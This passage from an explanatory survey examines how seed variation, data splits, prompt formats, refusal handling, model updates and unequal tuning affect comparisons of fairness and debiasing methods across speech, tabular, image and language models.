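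The study also shows that adding test data barely reduces the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded the accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for the ratio became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219.

Some of the variation in these measures is variation in accuracy. The ratio for accents had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, and adjusting for that rate left only 4% of the ratio's variance between seeds, compared with 81% for the main measure. Without dropout, the standard deviation on the main measure was still 78% as large, so dropout was not the main cause of the variation. This is consistent with the finding of Ganesh and colleagues about data order, although small differences in how the hardware added numbers could also have contributed.

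With 960 hours of more varied speech, the standard deviation from seeds was larger than that from compression on only 6 of the 30 combinations, compared with 23 at 460 hours. On the main measure, the ratio of the seed standard deviation to the compression standard deviation fell from 2.82 to 1.08. But the quantity of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the variation between seeds increased by a factor of 1.37 when the data grew from 100 to 460 hours. Training for three epochs instead of one also increased it, by a factor of 1.20.

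### How far apart two single runs must be

The measured variation gives a minimum difference for comparing two systems that researchers trained once each. Suppose both systems have the same expected gap, and each run varies around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of a difference between two independent runs is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If the distribution is normal, 95% of such differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. A difference therefore exceeds what seeds usually produce only if it is larger than

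$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma.$$

On the main measure at 460 hours, $\sigma$ was 0.108, which gives 0.30. If two speech systems have normalized gaps of 0.60 and 0.40 from one run each, retraining could easily reverse their order.

Averaging over $n$ runs per system divides the threshold by $\sqrt{n}$, so five runs each would lower it from 0.30 to 0.13. If a debiasing method makes training less stable, $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$ replaces $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the two systems' standard deviations across seeds. The threshold covers only variation between seeds, not the additional uncertainty from the test items.

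Passing the threshold is a different matter from being likely to detect a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$, each system needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. For the ethnicity ratio, where $\sigma$ was 0.278, detecting a difference of 0.5 takes five runs per system. With 960 hours of data, one was enough. For the accent ratio at 460 hours it takes 94, which Ginjala and colleagues interpret as "more than anyone will train".

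The threshold of 0.30 does not transfer to other models, datasets or metrics, and it is imprecise even for the combination used here. If the scores are roughly normal, an estimate of $\sigma$ from six runs is compatible with a threshold anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.70. With three runs, a common number in the reproductions described earlier, the true $\sigma$ could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

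### Data splits

Ganesh and colleagues kept the same split throughout, so their results do not show how much the choice of split matters. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues had examined this earlier in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), using a benchmark of fairness methods for tabular data, where each row describes a person. They found that the methods tended to be sensitive to how the data were divided into training and test sets and to how the data were prepared, and took this as a sign that fairness interventions might be more brittle than previously thought. Feffer and colleagues, in a study that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes, likewise describe mitigation strategies as "typically unstable across different data splits" and test whether combining several models makes them more stable.

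A new split changes both the training data and the test data, so differences between splits combine the effects of both. If the code also draws a new training seed for every split, the differences combine all three sources of variation. This is fine for estimating the total variation, but it doesn't show whether a larger test set or more training runs would reduce it.

When a second team lacks the original split files, as happened with MORAL, its result includes variation from using a different random split. This variation can raise or lower the score, and averaging over many splits reduces it. A balanced test set, by contrast, shifts the expected score in one direction.

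In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran eight debiasing methods 20 times on each task, each time with a new random split into 70% training and 30% test data. Their tasks with a single protected attribute combined five datasets with four kinds of classifier. In 84 of the 256 combinations of method and task (33%), the method made no statistically significant difference to how often the disadvantaged group got the favourable prediction. A single split would have shown some change in most of those cases, which a paper could have reported as an improvement or as harm.

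How much results vary between random splits depends heavily on the size of the dataset. The German credit data that Chen and colleagues used cover 1,000 people, so each test set has 300. If 90 of them belong to the smaller group and the model approves 70% of each group, the measured gap in approval rates has a standard error of almost six percentage points. The Adult data yield test sets of more than 13,000 people, so the standard error is much smaller.

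Twenty random splits of one dataset contain less information than 20 new samples would, because the splits overlap. With a 70/30 split, two test sets share about 30% of their people on average, and two training sets share about 70%. Repeated splitting also can't correct for an unrepresentative dataset. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that a random test set tends to share the training set's biases, and so may not match the population the model will later face.

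### Studies where the seed hardly mattered

Several studies from 2026 found little variation between seeds. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested a method that removes information about group membership from a model's internal representation. It made the demographic parity difference small, as intended, but often increased the equalized odds difference. These are the equalized odds differences for each of three seeds, on data from which they had removed half of the positive cases in one group:

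| Dataset | Test rows in the full data | Untreated model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 12,084 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.28, 0.32, 0.33 |
| Adult | 9,765 | 0.30, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.41 |
| Taiwan credit | 6,000 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.16, 0.11, 0.15 |
| COMPAS | 1,056 | 0.13, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.13, 0.10, 0.09 |
| Communities & Crime | 400 | 0.18, 0.23, 0.19 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.23 |

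On the Dutch data, any single pair of runs would have led to the right conclusion. On Communities & Crime, the smallest dataset, the method appears to add between 0.04 and 0.17, depending on the seed. Parikh and colleagues say this is the only dataset on which variation between seeds is comparable to the method's effect.

The same paper contains a much larger discrepancy that seeds can't explain. For a variant of the method that compares only people with the same true outcome, it reports an average equalized odds difference of 0.08 on Adult over three seeds, but its results for the individual seeds are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48. The figures probably come from different configurations, and anyone who copied a baseline score from this paper would have to find out which configuration produced it.

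In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) evaluated methods that adjust predictions of whether college students will succeed. They ran one method with 20 seeds and found no change in any rate by gender or residency. The only variation was in the third decimal place, for 778 students of unknown age. But this was an easy test, because the main prediction model stayed fixed and the seed affected only a simple auxiliary model. For gender, the method did not change any predictions in any run, so those rates could not vary.

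Those results were imprecise even without seed variation. The test set included 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown. The model correctly predicted success for 66.7% of those who went on to succeed, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 44% to 88%. The reported rates imply that only 18 of the 42 students succeeded. Unlike in the speech study, the important uncertainty showed up in the bootstrap rather than across repeated seeds.

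How much results vary between seeds also depends on the type of measure. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with three seeds on each of two datasets, and its bias score had a standard deviation of only 0.003. That score comes from the model's internal representations, so small changes in them shift it only slightly. A fairness gap can vary more because it depends on yes-or-no decisions, and a tiny change can push someone across the cut-off.

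*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) reports the opposite of the usual pattern. On two small medical and criminal-justice datasets, stronger debiasing consistently improved the fairness score over five seeds, while predictive performance was more sensitive to the sample. The score measures whether similar people get similar predictions, averaged over individuals, so it does not depend on the rate for one small group. Each seed determined both the starting weights and the data split, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

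## Prompt formats, answer formats and changing models

Researchers who test a language model by prompting it have no training seed to vary, because they don't train anything, but their scores still depend on how they word the question, which answers they allow and how they turn the model's text into a number. Survey researchers have long known that question format influences people's answers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to language models and notes that bias evaluations commonly use a single answer format.

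### One question in five formats

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, use the example of a poor and a rich person who walk into a bar. The question is who wore dirty clothes, and nothing in the text settles it. Suppose a researcher asks one unchanged model this question 100 times in each of five formats. These numbers are invented:

| Format | Poor person | Rich person | Neither | Measured bias (poor minus rich) |
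|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 20 | 5 | 75 | 15 |
| Three options, including "cannot be determined" | 8 | 2 | 90 | 6 |
| Two options, poor person first | 85 | 15 | 0 | 70 |
| Two options, rich person first | 55 | 45 | 0 | 10 |
| Two options, poor person first, with a request to reason | 95 | 5 | 0 | 90 |

In free text, the model can answer "I don't know", name both people or change the subject. Someone has to sort these replies, and the score depends on how strictly they do it. The three-option format removes that problem, but it also offers "cannot be determined" as an answer, so the model names a person less often.

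Without that option, the model has to give the 90 cautious answers to one person or the other, and a small lean becomes a large measured bias. The order of the options matters because models can favour a position or a letter. The average over both orders is 40, but a researcher who always lists the poor person first would report 70. Reasoning can change the answer because it becomes part of the text the model continues. The model may write that the information is missing, or it may write a justification for the stereotype and then follow it.

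### Forcing a comparison between groups

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* measured several of these effects on real models. Its main analysis uses five of its nine standardized benchmarks and covers ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 14 to 120 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 25 times. In one format, each prompt is about a single person, as in "Should the school hire Mary?", with a separate prompt about James. In the other, the prompt asks which of the two the school should hire. Each comparison is run with the options in both orders.

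The measure is the parity gap, which is 0 when the model favours both sides equally and 1 or −1 when it always favours the same side. In the comparison format, it is the share of choices for one side minus the share for the other. These are the sizes of the gender gaps for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The model reasoned first except in the "direct answer" column:

| Test | One at a time | Comparison | Comparison, direct answer | Comparison with "Prefer not to answer" |
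|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| RedditBias (stereotypes from Reddit) | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DiscrimEvalGen (who should get a benefit) | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| DecodingTrust (who wrote a toxic sentence) | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

A paper using DiscrimEvalGen could report, depending on the format, that this model treats men and women identically or that it strongly favours women. The other models also had larger gaps in the comparison format on nearly every test. The difference between the formats almost disappeared when the text contained enough information to answer the question.

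*To Compare, or Not to Compare* interprets the larger gaps as prejudice that the isolated questions fail to reveal. But the two formats also measure different things. A model that would hire both Mary and James can answer yes twice and get a gap of 0, but in a comparison it has to reject one of them. Even a very slight preference can decide every answer. The forced choice is more informative about a system that has to choose between people than about one that assesses each person separately.

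Removing the request to reason shrank most comparison gaps, but the direct answers were also limited to five tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2,000 for answers with reasoning. The score excludes answers without a readable choice, so one column may be missing a larger share of answers than the other.

The study also found signs of position effects. When Llama 4 Scout's output on DiscrimEvalGen described its choice as random, the model picked the same group in both option orders only 35% of the time, whereas fair coin flips would match half the time.

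### Word probabilities and generated answers

Researchers with access to a model's internal probabilities can read how likely it is to continue with each option, without having it answer. Suppose the stereotyped answer has a probability of 0.55 and the other answer 0.45, a difference of 0.10. If the researchers instead let the model give its most probable answer, it gives the stereotyped one every time, and the difference is 1.00. If a small change of wording then lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer to 0.49 and raises the other to 0.51, the difference in probabilities moves from 0.10 to −0.02, but the difference in answers moves from 1.00 to −1.00.

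*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* compared both ways of scoring on six open models. The prompts described a person by a physical attribute, such as long hair, and the researchers recorded whether the model referred to that person as "he", "she" or "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction such as "Complete the following description". To measure the effect, they added up the absolute changes in the three pronouns' shares and halved the sum:

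$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}|P_1(g)-P_2(g)|$$

The shift is the amount of probability that moves from one pronoun to another. For example, if "he" falls from 0.7 to 0.3, "they" rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and "she" stays at 0.2, the shift is 0.4. For most models, these changes to the prompt shifted word probabilities by about 0.5 on average, generally from "he" to "they". Generated answers shifted even more.

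Some of the shift towards "they" may come from the answer options. In the printed multiple-choice templates, the prompt that mentions pronouns offers "They" where the other prompt offers "She". This difference can't explain the shifts in tasks without such options, but it makes the multiple-choice result harder to interpret.

A required answer format can also change what the model chooses. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) had models give both a choice and a short explanation. A model's choice matched its choice in the original format in only 61.2% of comparable cases. In a separate analysis of 7,959 responses, 31.2% combined a stereotyped choice with an explanation that did not endorse the stereotype. Whether such a response counts as biased depends on which part the researcher scores.

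### Refusals and invalid answers

Suppose a model gives 30 stereotyped answers, 10 answers against the stereotype and 60 refusals. The stereotyped share is 75% if the researcher drops the refusals and 30% if the researcher counts them. In the second case, a paper could report that 70% of the answers were free of stereotypes. Refusing more often would improve the 30% figure, as it would the original BBQ score, but not necessarily the 75% figure.

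Published studies differ in how they handle outputs without a usable answer. Gan and colleagues treat an abstention as missing data, not as an unbiased answer. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* excludes a combination of model, task and prompt from the analysis of generated answers if more than 60% of its outputs contain no pronoun. This removed between two and five of the 11 combinations for each model. A combination with 58% unusable outputs stayed in, so its score is based on the other 42%.

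*To Compare, or Not to Compare* drops unreadable answers, but it counts the model as perfectly balanced on any question that produces no definite choice. This rule matters when the model can decline to answer. Llama 3.1 chose "Prefer not to answer" in 92.6% of its BBQ comparisons, and its gap fell from 0.26 to 0.14. Part of that fall could come from questions on which it never chose a person. Dropping those questions would show how strongly the model leans when it does choose.

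The paper describes the neutral option's effect on the gap as marginal and rarely more than five percentage points. But in its own results for gender, the gap changed by at least five points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and test. On BBQ, the gap shrank by at least that much for nine of the ten models.

Invalid answers can make a broken model look fair. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (Xia, 2025) tested a baseline that changes a model's internal activations and found that 97% of its outputs were invalid. The study's stereotype score is the percentage of outputs that choose the stereotyped option, so this baseline could score at most 3%, compared with 61% for the untreated model on StereoSet. A table with only the stereotype score would have ranked the baseline first, but Xia reports the invalid rate separately and treats the baseline as a failure.

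### Equivalent wordings and repeated calls

A score can change between two prompts even if the wording has no effect, because a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try. Gan and colleagues separated the effect of wording from this variation. They showed eight models 200 stereotype statements and asked whether they agreed, using five equivalent questions such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero.

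For 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once across the five wordings. In a subset of 320 combinations, the answer changed in 10.5% of cases on average across three different wordings, and in 6.3% across three identical calls. Repeating the same prompt therefore produced more than half as many changes as rewording it, even at temperature zero.

The extra 4.25 points from wording have a 95% interval of 0.97 to 7.47 if the 320 combinations are treated as independent. They aren't fully independent, since each model contributes 40 of them. Resampling whole models widens the interval to −0.53 to 8.97, which includes zero. The evidence for a wording effect is therefore reasonable for these eight models but weak for other models.

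The share of biased answers varied across the five wordings by 5 to 14 points, depending on the model, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. Changing the type of task affected the ranking more. Gan and colleagues rewrote the same 200 statements in the styles of four bias tests, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. GPT-5.4's measured bias was 6.75 points lower than LLaMA-3 70B's in the BBQ style but 24 points higher in the CrowS-Pairs style. A manual check found critical faults in 17 of 200 rewritten items, but all nine reversals remained when the researchers excluded those items.

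Using more prompt formats need not require more model calls. Gan and colleagues took each model's average over 360 prompt templates as a reference and tried to estimate it from 200 answers. The estimate was off by an average of 10.63 points when all 200 answers came from one template, but by 1.86 when they drew the answers at random from all the templates. The reference is an average over only the templates they chose, so it is not the model's true bias.

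### When the debiasing method is a prompt

Prompt sensitivity causes an additional problem for debiasing methods that are themselves prompts. Researchers can ask a retrained model and the untreated model the same question, but a prompt method adds its own text to the question. A before-and-after comparison then combines the effect of the debiasing idea with the effect of changing the prompt format.

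The second effect can be large. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* took an existing test of whether models associate activities with women or men and put the words "Gender Bias Test:" before each question. On one version of the test, this lowered the bias score of Flan-T5-XXL from 0.80 to 0.19 and that of Flan-T5-Large from 0.42 to −0.10, although the label contains no instruction to be fair. A debiasing prompt that mentions gender may work partly in the same way. It would then seem to achieve less on a benchmark whose questions already mention gender, because those questions would already have lowered the model's bias score without the prompt.

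Debiasing prompts can also change the answer format. Of the 11 instructions Sivakumar and colleagues tried, one tells the model to say "Unknown" if required, and another asks it to reason about each option. A method in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) ends a BBQ question with a phrase that introduces "the answer that does not contain bias". If one of the options is "Can't be determined", the phrase almost points to that option, which could make the model abstain even when the text contains the answer.

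*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports this side effect in a different setting, where language models judge which of two answers is better. Stronger instructions to ignore citations stopped the judges from preferring worse answers that had citations, but the judges also began declaring ties between answers that people had found to differ in quality.

When a debiasing method adds text to the prompt, a neutral text of similar form is a useful control. Sivakumar and colleagues tested a method that puts reversed stereotypes before the question, such as "most flutists are men" and "most drummers are women", and compared it with neutral sentences such as "all people are alive". The average bias score of Llama 3 8B was 27.79 with no added text, 28.89 with the neutral sentences and 9.33 with the reversed stereotypes. The reduction therefore came mostly from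 the content of the added text, at least for this model.

### Prompt methods on different models

Even a prompt method that passes this control may not work on another model. Sivakumar and colleagues tested several on WinoBias, which contains 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to decide which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often the model picked it when the pronoun was male and when it was female, then averaged the absolute differences. Zero is ideal:

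| Prompt method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.79 | 9.88 | 28.23 | unclear |
| Fairness instruction | 25.83 | 11.81 | 29.72 | 27.10 |
| Asking the model to remove bias from its answer | 29.59 | 10.62 | 29.58 | 27.16 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original terms | 5.67 | 5.98 | 17.98 | 16.39 |
| Reversed stereotypes with "all" | 18.05 | 28.96 | 15.48 | 15.88 |
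| Reversed stereotypes with "most" | 9.33 | 18.12 | 12.27 | 19.86 |

The placeholder method did best on both Llama models, and reversed stereotypes with "most" did best on Falcon, each by more than three points. Repeated runs had standard deviations of about one point or less, so these leads are unlikely to be due to chance. On Mistral, reversed stereotypes with "all" and the placeholder method were too close to rank. On Falcon, the placeholder method also lowered accuracy on unambiguous sentences from 92.8% to 77.1%.

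A prompt that stated reversed stereotypes with the word "all" reduced the bias score of Llama 3 8B by about a third but nearly tripled that of the 70B version. The larger model started with much less bias, and the prompt pushed its score past zero, into bias in the opposite direction. A paper that tested only the smaller model would have recommended a prompt that makes the larger one more biased.

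Another method, which combines instructions with self-reflection, has no score for Llama 3 70B because the model rewrote the sentences instead of answering the question. Mistral's baseline score is unclear because the paper prints the same figures for Mistral and Llama 3 8B in every column, presumably by mistake. The scores with neutral sentences suggest that the figures are Llama's, so a later paper that copied Mistral's baseline from this table would probably be reporting Llama's result.

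### Models that other researchers cannot obtain

A second team needs the same model to reproduce any of these results. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* could not reproduce many of the results that the study introducing the activities test reported for two further models. That study's released code loads several models from file paths on the original researchers' computers, which other teams can't access. Even a recognizable folder name may not show the exact version or whether someone had trained the model further. The new study therefore used only the Flan-T5 models, which are public.

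Hosted models, which run on a provider's computers and receive prompts over the internet, cause a similar problem on a larger scale. The provider can update a model without changing its name, change the hidden instructions or filters around it, or withdraw it. Researchers also can't always take the same measurements on hosted models as on open ones. Gan and colleagues ran their word-probability checks on only two open models because the closed ones did not provide equivalent probabilities.

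An update to a hosted model can distort a comparison without anyone noticing. Suppose that in March an untreated model has a fairness gap of 0.20, and method A reduces it to 0.12. The provider then updates the model, and in September the untreated version has a gap of 0.11, which method B reduces to 0.09. A paper that copies A's March score will rank B first, although A reduced the gap by 0.08 and B by only 0.02. The WinoBias results are a reason not to guess how A would perform on the updated model without testing it.

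Recording the exact model version and test date helps readers see whether two scores come from the same model. If the provider still offers that version, another team can request it. If the model's score without debiasing has changed under the same prompts and settings, the record also helps the team judge whether an update could be the cause. A date alone identifies the model only if the provider has published when each update took effect.

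Neither record brings back a withdrawn model or guarantees the same answers from one that is still available. Repeated calls can give different answers even without an update, as the 6.3% figure shows. If researchers also save every prompt and raw answer, others can check the scoring, apply a different rule for refusals or calculate another metric. But saved answers cover only the prompts already sent, so they can't show how a new debiasing prompt would have performed on the old model.

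## What changes when methods are rerun under one protocol

One team can remove many of these differences by running a whole set of debiasing methods itself, with the same models, data and metrics. Published papers rarely agree on one ranking that such a rerun could test. Most rank their own new method first, so most of those methods must lose first place in a shared table. The rerun is more useful for checking whether any method leads consistently, and whether its lead is larger than the variation between runs.

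### Five early methods for language models

Meade and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in 2021. They tested five methods on BERT, GPT-2 and two other early language models, separately for gender, race and religion. The methods were counterfactual data augmentation, Self-Debias, SentenceDebias, Dropout and INLP. Dropout trains the model further with more of its network randomly switched off. INLP trains a classifier to detect an attribute such as gender in the model's internal representations, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats this many times.

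The table gives the method that came closest to the ideal on each of three bias tests, with the score before and after debiasing:

| Model and bias | SEAT (ideal 0) | StereoSet (ideal 50) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | INLP (0.62 to 0.20) | INLP (60.28 to 57.25) | INLP (57.25 to 51.15) |
| BERT, race | Dropout (0.62 to 0.55) | Self-Debias (57.03 to 54.30) | Augmentation and Self-Debias (62.33 to 56.70) |
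| BERT, religion | Augmentation (0.49 to 0.34) | Self-Debias (59.70 to 57.26) | Dropout (62.86 to 55.24) |
| GPT-2, gender | Untreated model (0.11) | SentenceDebias (62.65 to 56.05) | INLP (56.87 to 53.44) |
| GPT-2, race | Augmentation (0.45 to 0.14) | SentenceDebias (58.90 to 56.43) | Self-Debias (59.69 to 53.29) |
| GPT-2, religion | Dropout (0.38 to 0.13) | SentenceDebias (63.26 to 59.62) | Augmentation (62.86 to 51.43) |

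Each of the five methods performed best in at least one comparison. With BERT, INLP scored best on all three gender bias tests but worse than the untreated model on all three race bias tests. A paper that tested only gender bias in BERT could have accurately reported that INLP was the best method.

Meade and colleagues concluded that Self-Debias was the strongest method. It had the best score, or tied for it, in only four of the 12 StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs cells above, but it improved on the untreated model in all 12, so "strongest" here means most consistent. SEAT can't evaluate Self-Debias because the method doesn't change the representations that SEAT measures.

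They also concluded that the methods work less consistently for biases other than gender. On StereoSet, four of the five methods improved BERT's score for gender, but only two improved it for race. The GPT-2 results fit this pattern less well: three methods improved its score for gender, four for race and two for religion.

The gains often came with worse language modelling. When applied to gender, all five methods raised GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. SentenceDebias, which had the best StereoSet score for gender, raised it from 30.2 to 65.5. A model that chooses at random scores 50 on StereoSet, so some of the improvement in that score may come from damage to the model.

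### Eight methods for chat models

*BiasFreeBench* (October 2025) compares four prompting methods and four training methods on seven newer models. It lists seven recent debiasing papers, and none of them combined baselines of both kinds with a measure of bias in the model's written responses.

The first of its two test scenarios uses BBQ's ambiguous questions, and the score is the share of answers that are not stereotyped. The prompt instructs the model to choose one of two people, so a model that always picks one at random would score about 50%. The second scenario, FairMT-Bench, uses five-turn conversations with open-ended answers. GPT-4o-mini and two moderation tools vote on whether the last response is biased, and the score is the share of these responses judged unbiased.

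These are average scores over the four models on which all eight methods ran (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek chat model). Higher is better:

| Method | How it works | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | | 58.0 | 68.9 |
| Self-Awareness | Adds a warning about bias to the question | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| Self-Reflection | Asks the model to check its answer for bias and answer again | 75.5 | 86.5 |
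| Self-Help | Has the model rewrite the question without bias, then answer it in a new session | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Chain of thought | Asks for step-by-step reasoning that avoids bias | 81.2 | 95.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on responses that go against stereotypes | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| DPO | Trains the model to prefer those responses to stereotyped ones | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| Safe RLHF | Rewards helpful responses and penalizes harmful ones | 44.2 | 59.5 |
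| Task Vector | Trains a deliberately biased copy, then subtracts the change from the original model's parameters | 82.8 | 74.5 |

Between BBQ and FairMT-Bench, 21 of the 28 pairs of methods keep their order. Self-Help drops from first to fourth, probably because a long conversation is harder to rewrite than a short question. Chain of thought had the highest score for all seven models on FairMT-Bench and for five of the seven on BBQ. It is still only third by average score in the BBQ column above, because it did badly on the DeepSeek model (61.9, against 93.9 for Task Vector).

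*BiasFreeBench* concludes that prompt methods generally work better than training methods. Task Vector is an exception on BBQ, but it damaged the models. Llama's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 62.8% on a test of yes-or-no reading questions and from 94% to 60% on a test of everyday cause and effect, where guessing would give 50%. The task was also harder for the training methods, because most of them were trained on StereoSet sentences and then tested on new questions, while the prompts were applied directly to the test. Li and colleagues found that training methods worked better than prompts for decisions about income, reoffending and credit, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every use of a language model.

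Similar methods can have opposite effects in two studies. Self-Reflection raised Llama 3.1's BBQ score from 52.4 to 82.7. But *Self-Debias* (2026), a paper unrelated to the earlier method of that name, reports that the same Llama model lost 9.5 points on average when prompted to correct itself. The prompts and tests differed, so neither result refutes the other.

Task Vector needs a biased copy of the model, but the paper's training set-up pairs each question with the response that goes against the stereotype. A team trying to rebuild the method would have to check the code to find out which responses the copy was trained on.

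### Thirteen methods for images

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. The tasks include recognizing wavy hair in celebrity photographs and malignant growths in skin images. The study allows each method 100 to 200 tries per dataset to find good settings, then averages the results over five runs.

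The table compares the untreated model with whichever method had the smallest difference in accuracy between groups (in AUC for the two skin datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k). The last column applies the earlier threshold for seed variation to five runs each, $1.96\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/5}$. A smaller lead could easily come from variation between runs. All figures are in percentage points:

| Dataset | Untreated model | Smallest gap | Lead | Lead needed |
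|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 6.76 ± 0.34 | GapReg, 5.90 ± 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| UTKFace | 2.26 ± 0.65 | GapReg, 1.91 ± 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| FairFace | 0.87 ± 0.51 | GroupDRO, 0.60 ± 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Facet | 4.31 ± 1.13 | LAFTR, 2.82 ± 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| HAM10000 | 4.11 ± 2.08 | Bias Mimicking, 3.04 ± 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.99 |
| Fitz17k | 2.92 ± 1.14 | GapReg, 1.84 ± 2.01 | 1.08 | 2.03 |
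| Waterbirds | 2.87 ± 0.85 | FSCL, 1.10 ± 0.55 | 1.77 | 0.89 |

Only Waterbirds shows a clear lead, and its "groups" are birds photographed against water or land. The lead on CelebA barely passes, even though the comparison favours the methods because the best of 13 results is likely to be partly luck. Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the fairness methods do not significantly outperform a carefully tuned untreated model once accuracy is considered.

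Some effects on other metrics are far too large to be due to chance. On CelebA, a method called MCDP cut the demographic parity difference from 32.8 to 6.9 points, but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.3%. MCDP penalizes unequal prediction rates during training, so it was designed to reduce this difference.

Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment, which randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images without regard to group membership. It raised average accuracy or AUC on all seven datasets, but on five of them it produced a larger gap between groups than the untreated model did. The evidence that it improves fairness is therefore weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

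The study also tested vision-language models, which match images with text or answer questions about them, without training these models on the datasets. On CelebA, CLIP had a gap of 15.97 points. Two methods for debiasing it left gaps of 15.56 and 13.69, both about twice the gap of the ordinary image model. Larger models were not reliably fairer. The average gap fell from 10.5 points in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 3.2 in the largest, but rose from 10.1 in the smaller Llama 3.2 model to 11.1 in the larger.

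### Unequal tuning

Researchers who propose a method usually search carefully for settings that suit it, but they may run the baselines with default settings or settings chosen for another model. Part of the new method's lead can then come from the search.

Suppose an untreated model has a fairness gap of 0.20 and an accuracy of 85%. An old and a new debiasing method each have one setting, the strength of the debiasing, and a paper accepts only versions with an accuracy of at least 80%. These numbers are invented:

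| Strength | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the old method's default) | gap 0.16, accuracy 84% | gap 0.17, accuracy 84% |
| 0.5 | gap 0.12, accuracy 83% | gap 0.13, accuracy 82% |
| 1 | gap 0.08, accuracy 81% | gap 0.08, accuracy 81% |
| 2 | gap 0.05, accuracy 76% | gap 0.04, accuracy 75% |

The paper tests the new method at all four strengths and selects a strength of 1, which gives a gap of 0.08. It runs the old method only at its default strength and gets a gap of 0.16, so the new method appears to halve the gap. If the old method is also tested at all four strengths, its gap also falls to 0.08 and the new method's advantage disappears.

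Results from Tan and colleagues show how much the choice of optimizer (the procedure that updates a model's parameters in training) can affect the untreated model. On CelebA, its gap was 6.76 points with one optimizer and 7.89 with another, Adam. Three of the 13 debiasing methods have a smaller gap than the first baseline, while 12 have a smaller gap than the second. A paper that used the Adam baseline could therefore have reported that almost every method works.

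*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) measured the effect for postprocessing, one of the oldest baselines. Postprocessing applies a separate cut-off for each group to the scores a model gives people, so that error rates become more equal. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt identified two errors in such comparisons.

One error in comparing debiasing methods is to give them different underlying models. If the new method starts from more accurate scores, it will look better even if its way of achieving fairness is no better. The other error is to compare methods at different fairness gaps. Papers typically use postprocessing to remove the gap completely, while other methods only reduce it. If one method has 80% accuracy with no gap and another has 82% with a gap of 0.05, these results do not show which is better.

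Their remedy has three steps:

1. "Unprocess" every model, including those trained for fairness, by choosing the cut-offs for each group that give the highest accuracy and ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are.
2. Select the model with the highest accuracy on the validation data.
3. Choose new cut-offs for that one model at each permitted equalized odds difference, and compare it with the other methods at the same difference.

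"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" trained 11,000 models on six datasets of tabular records, with 50 random combinations of settings for each of 20 algorithms. In every case, postprocessing the most accurate model matched or beat the other methods at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model came from a fairness method, which suggests that the method helped by producing better scores.

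This is strong evidence against claims that other methods generally outperform postprocessing on tabular data, but it covers only five fairness methods and one kind of fairness. Postprocessing also requires the decision-maker to know each person's group, which isn't always possible.

### Whether a shared protocol is fair

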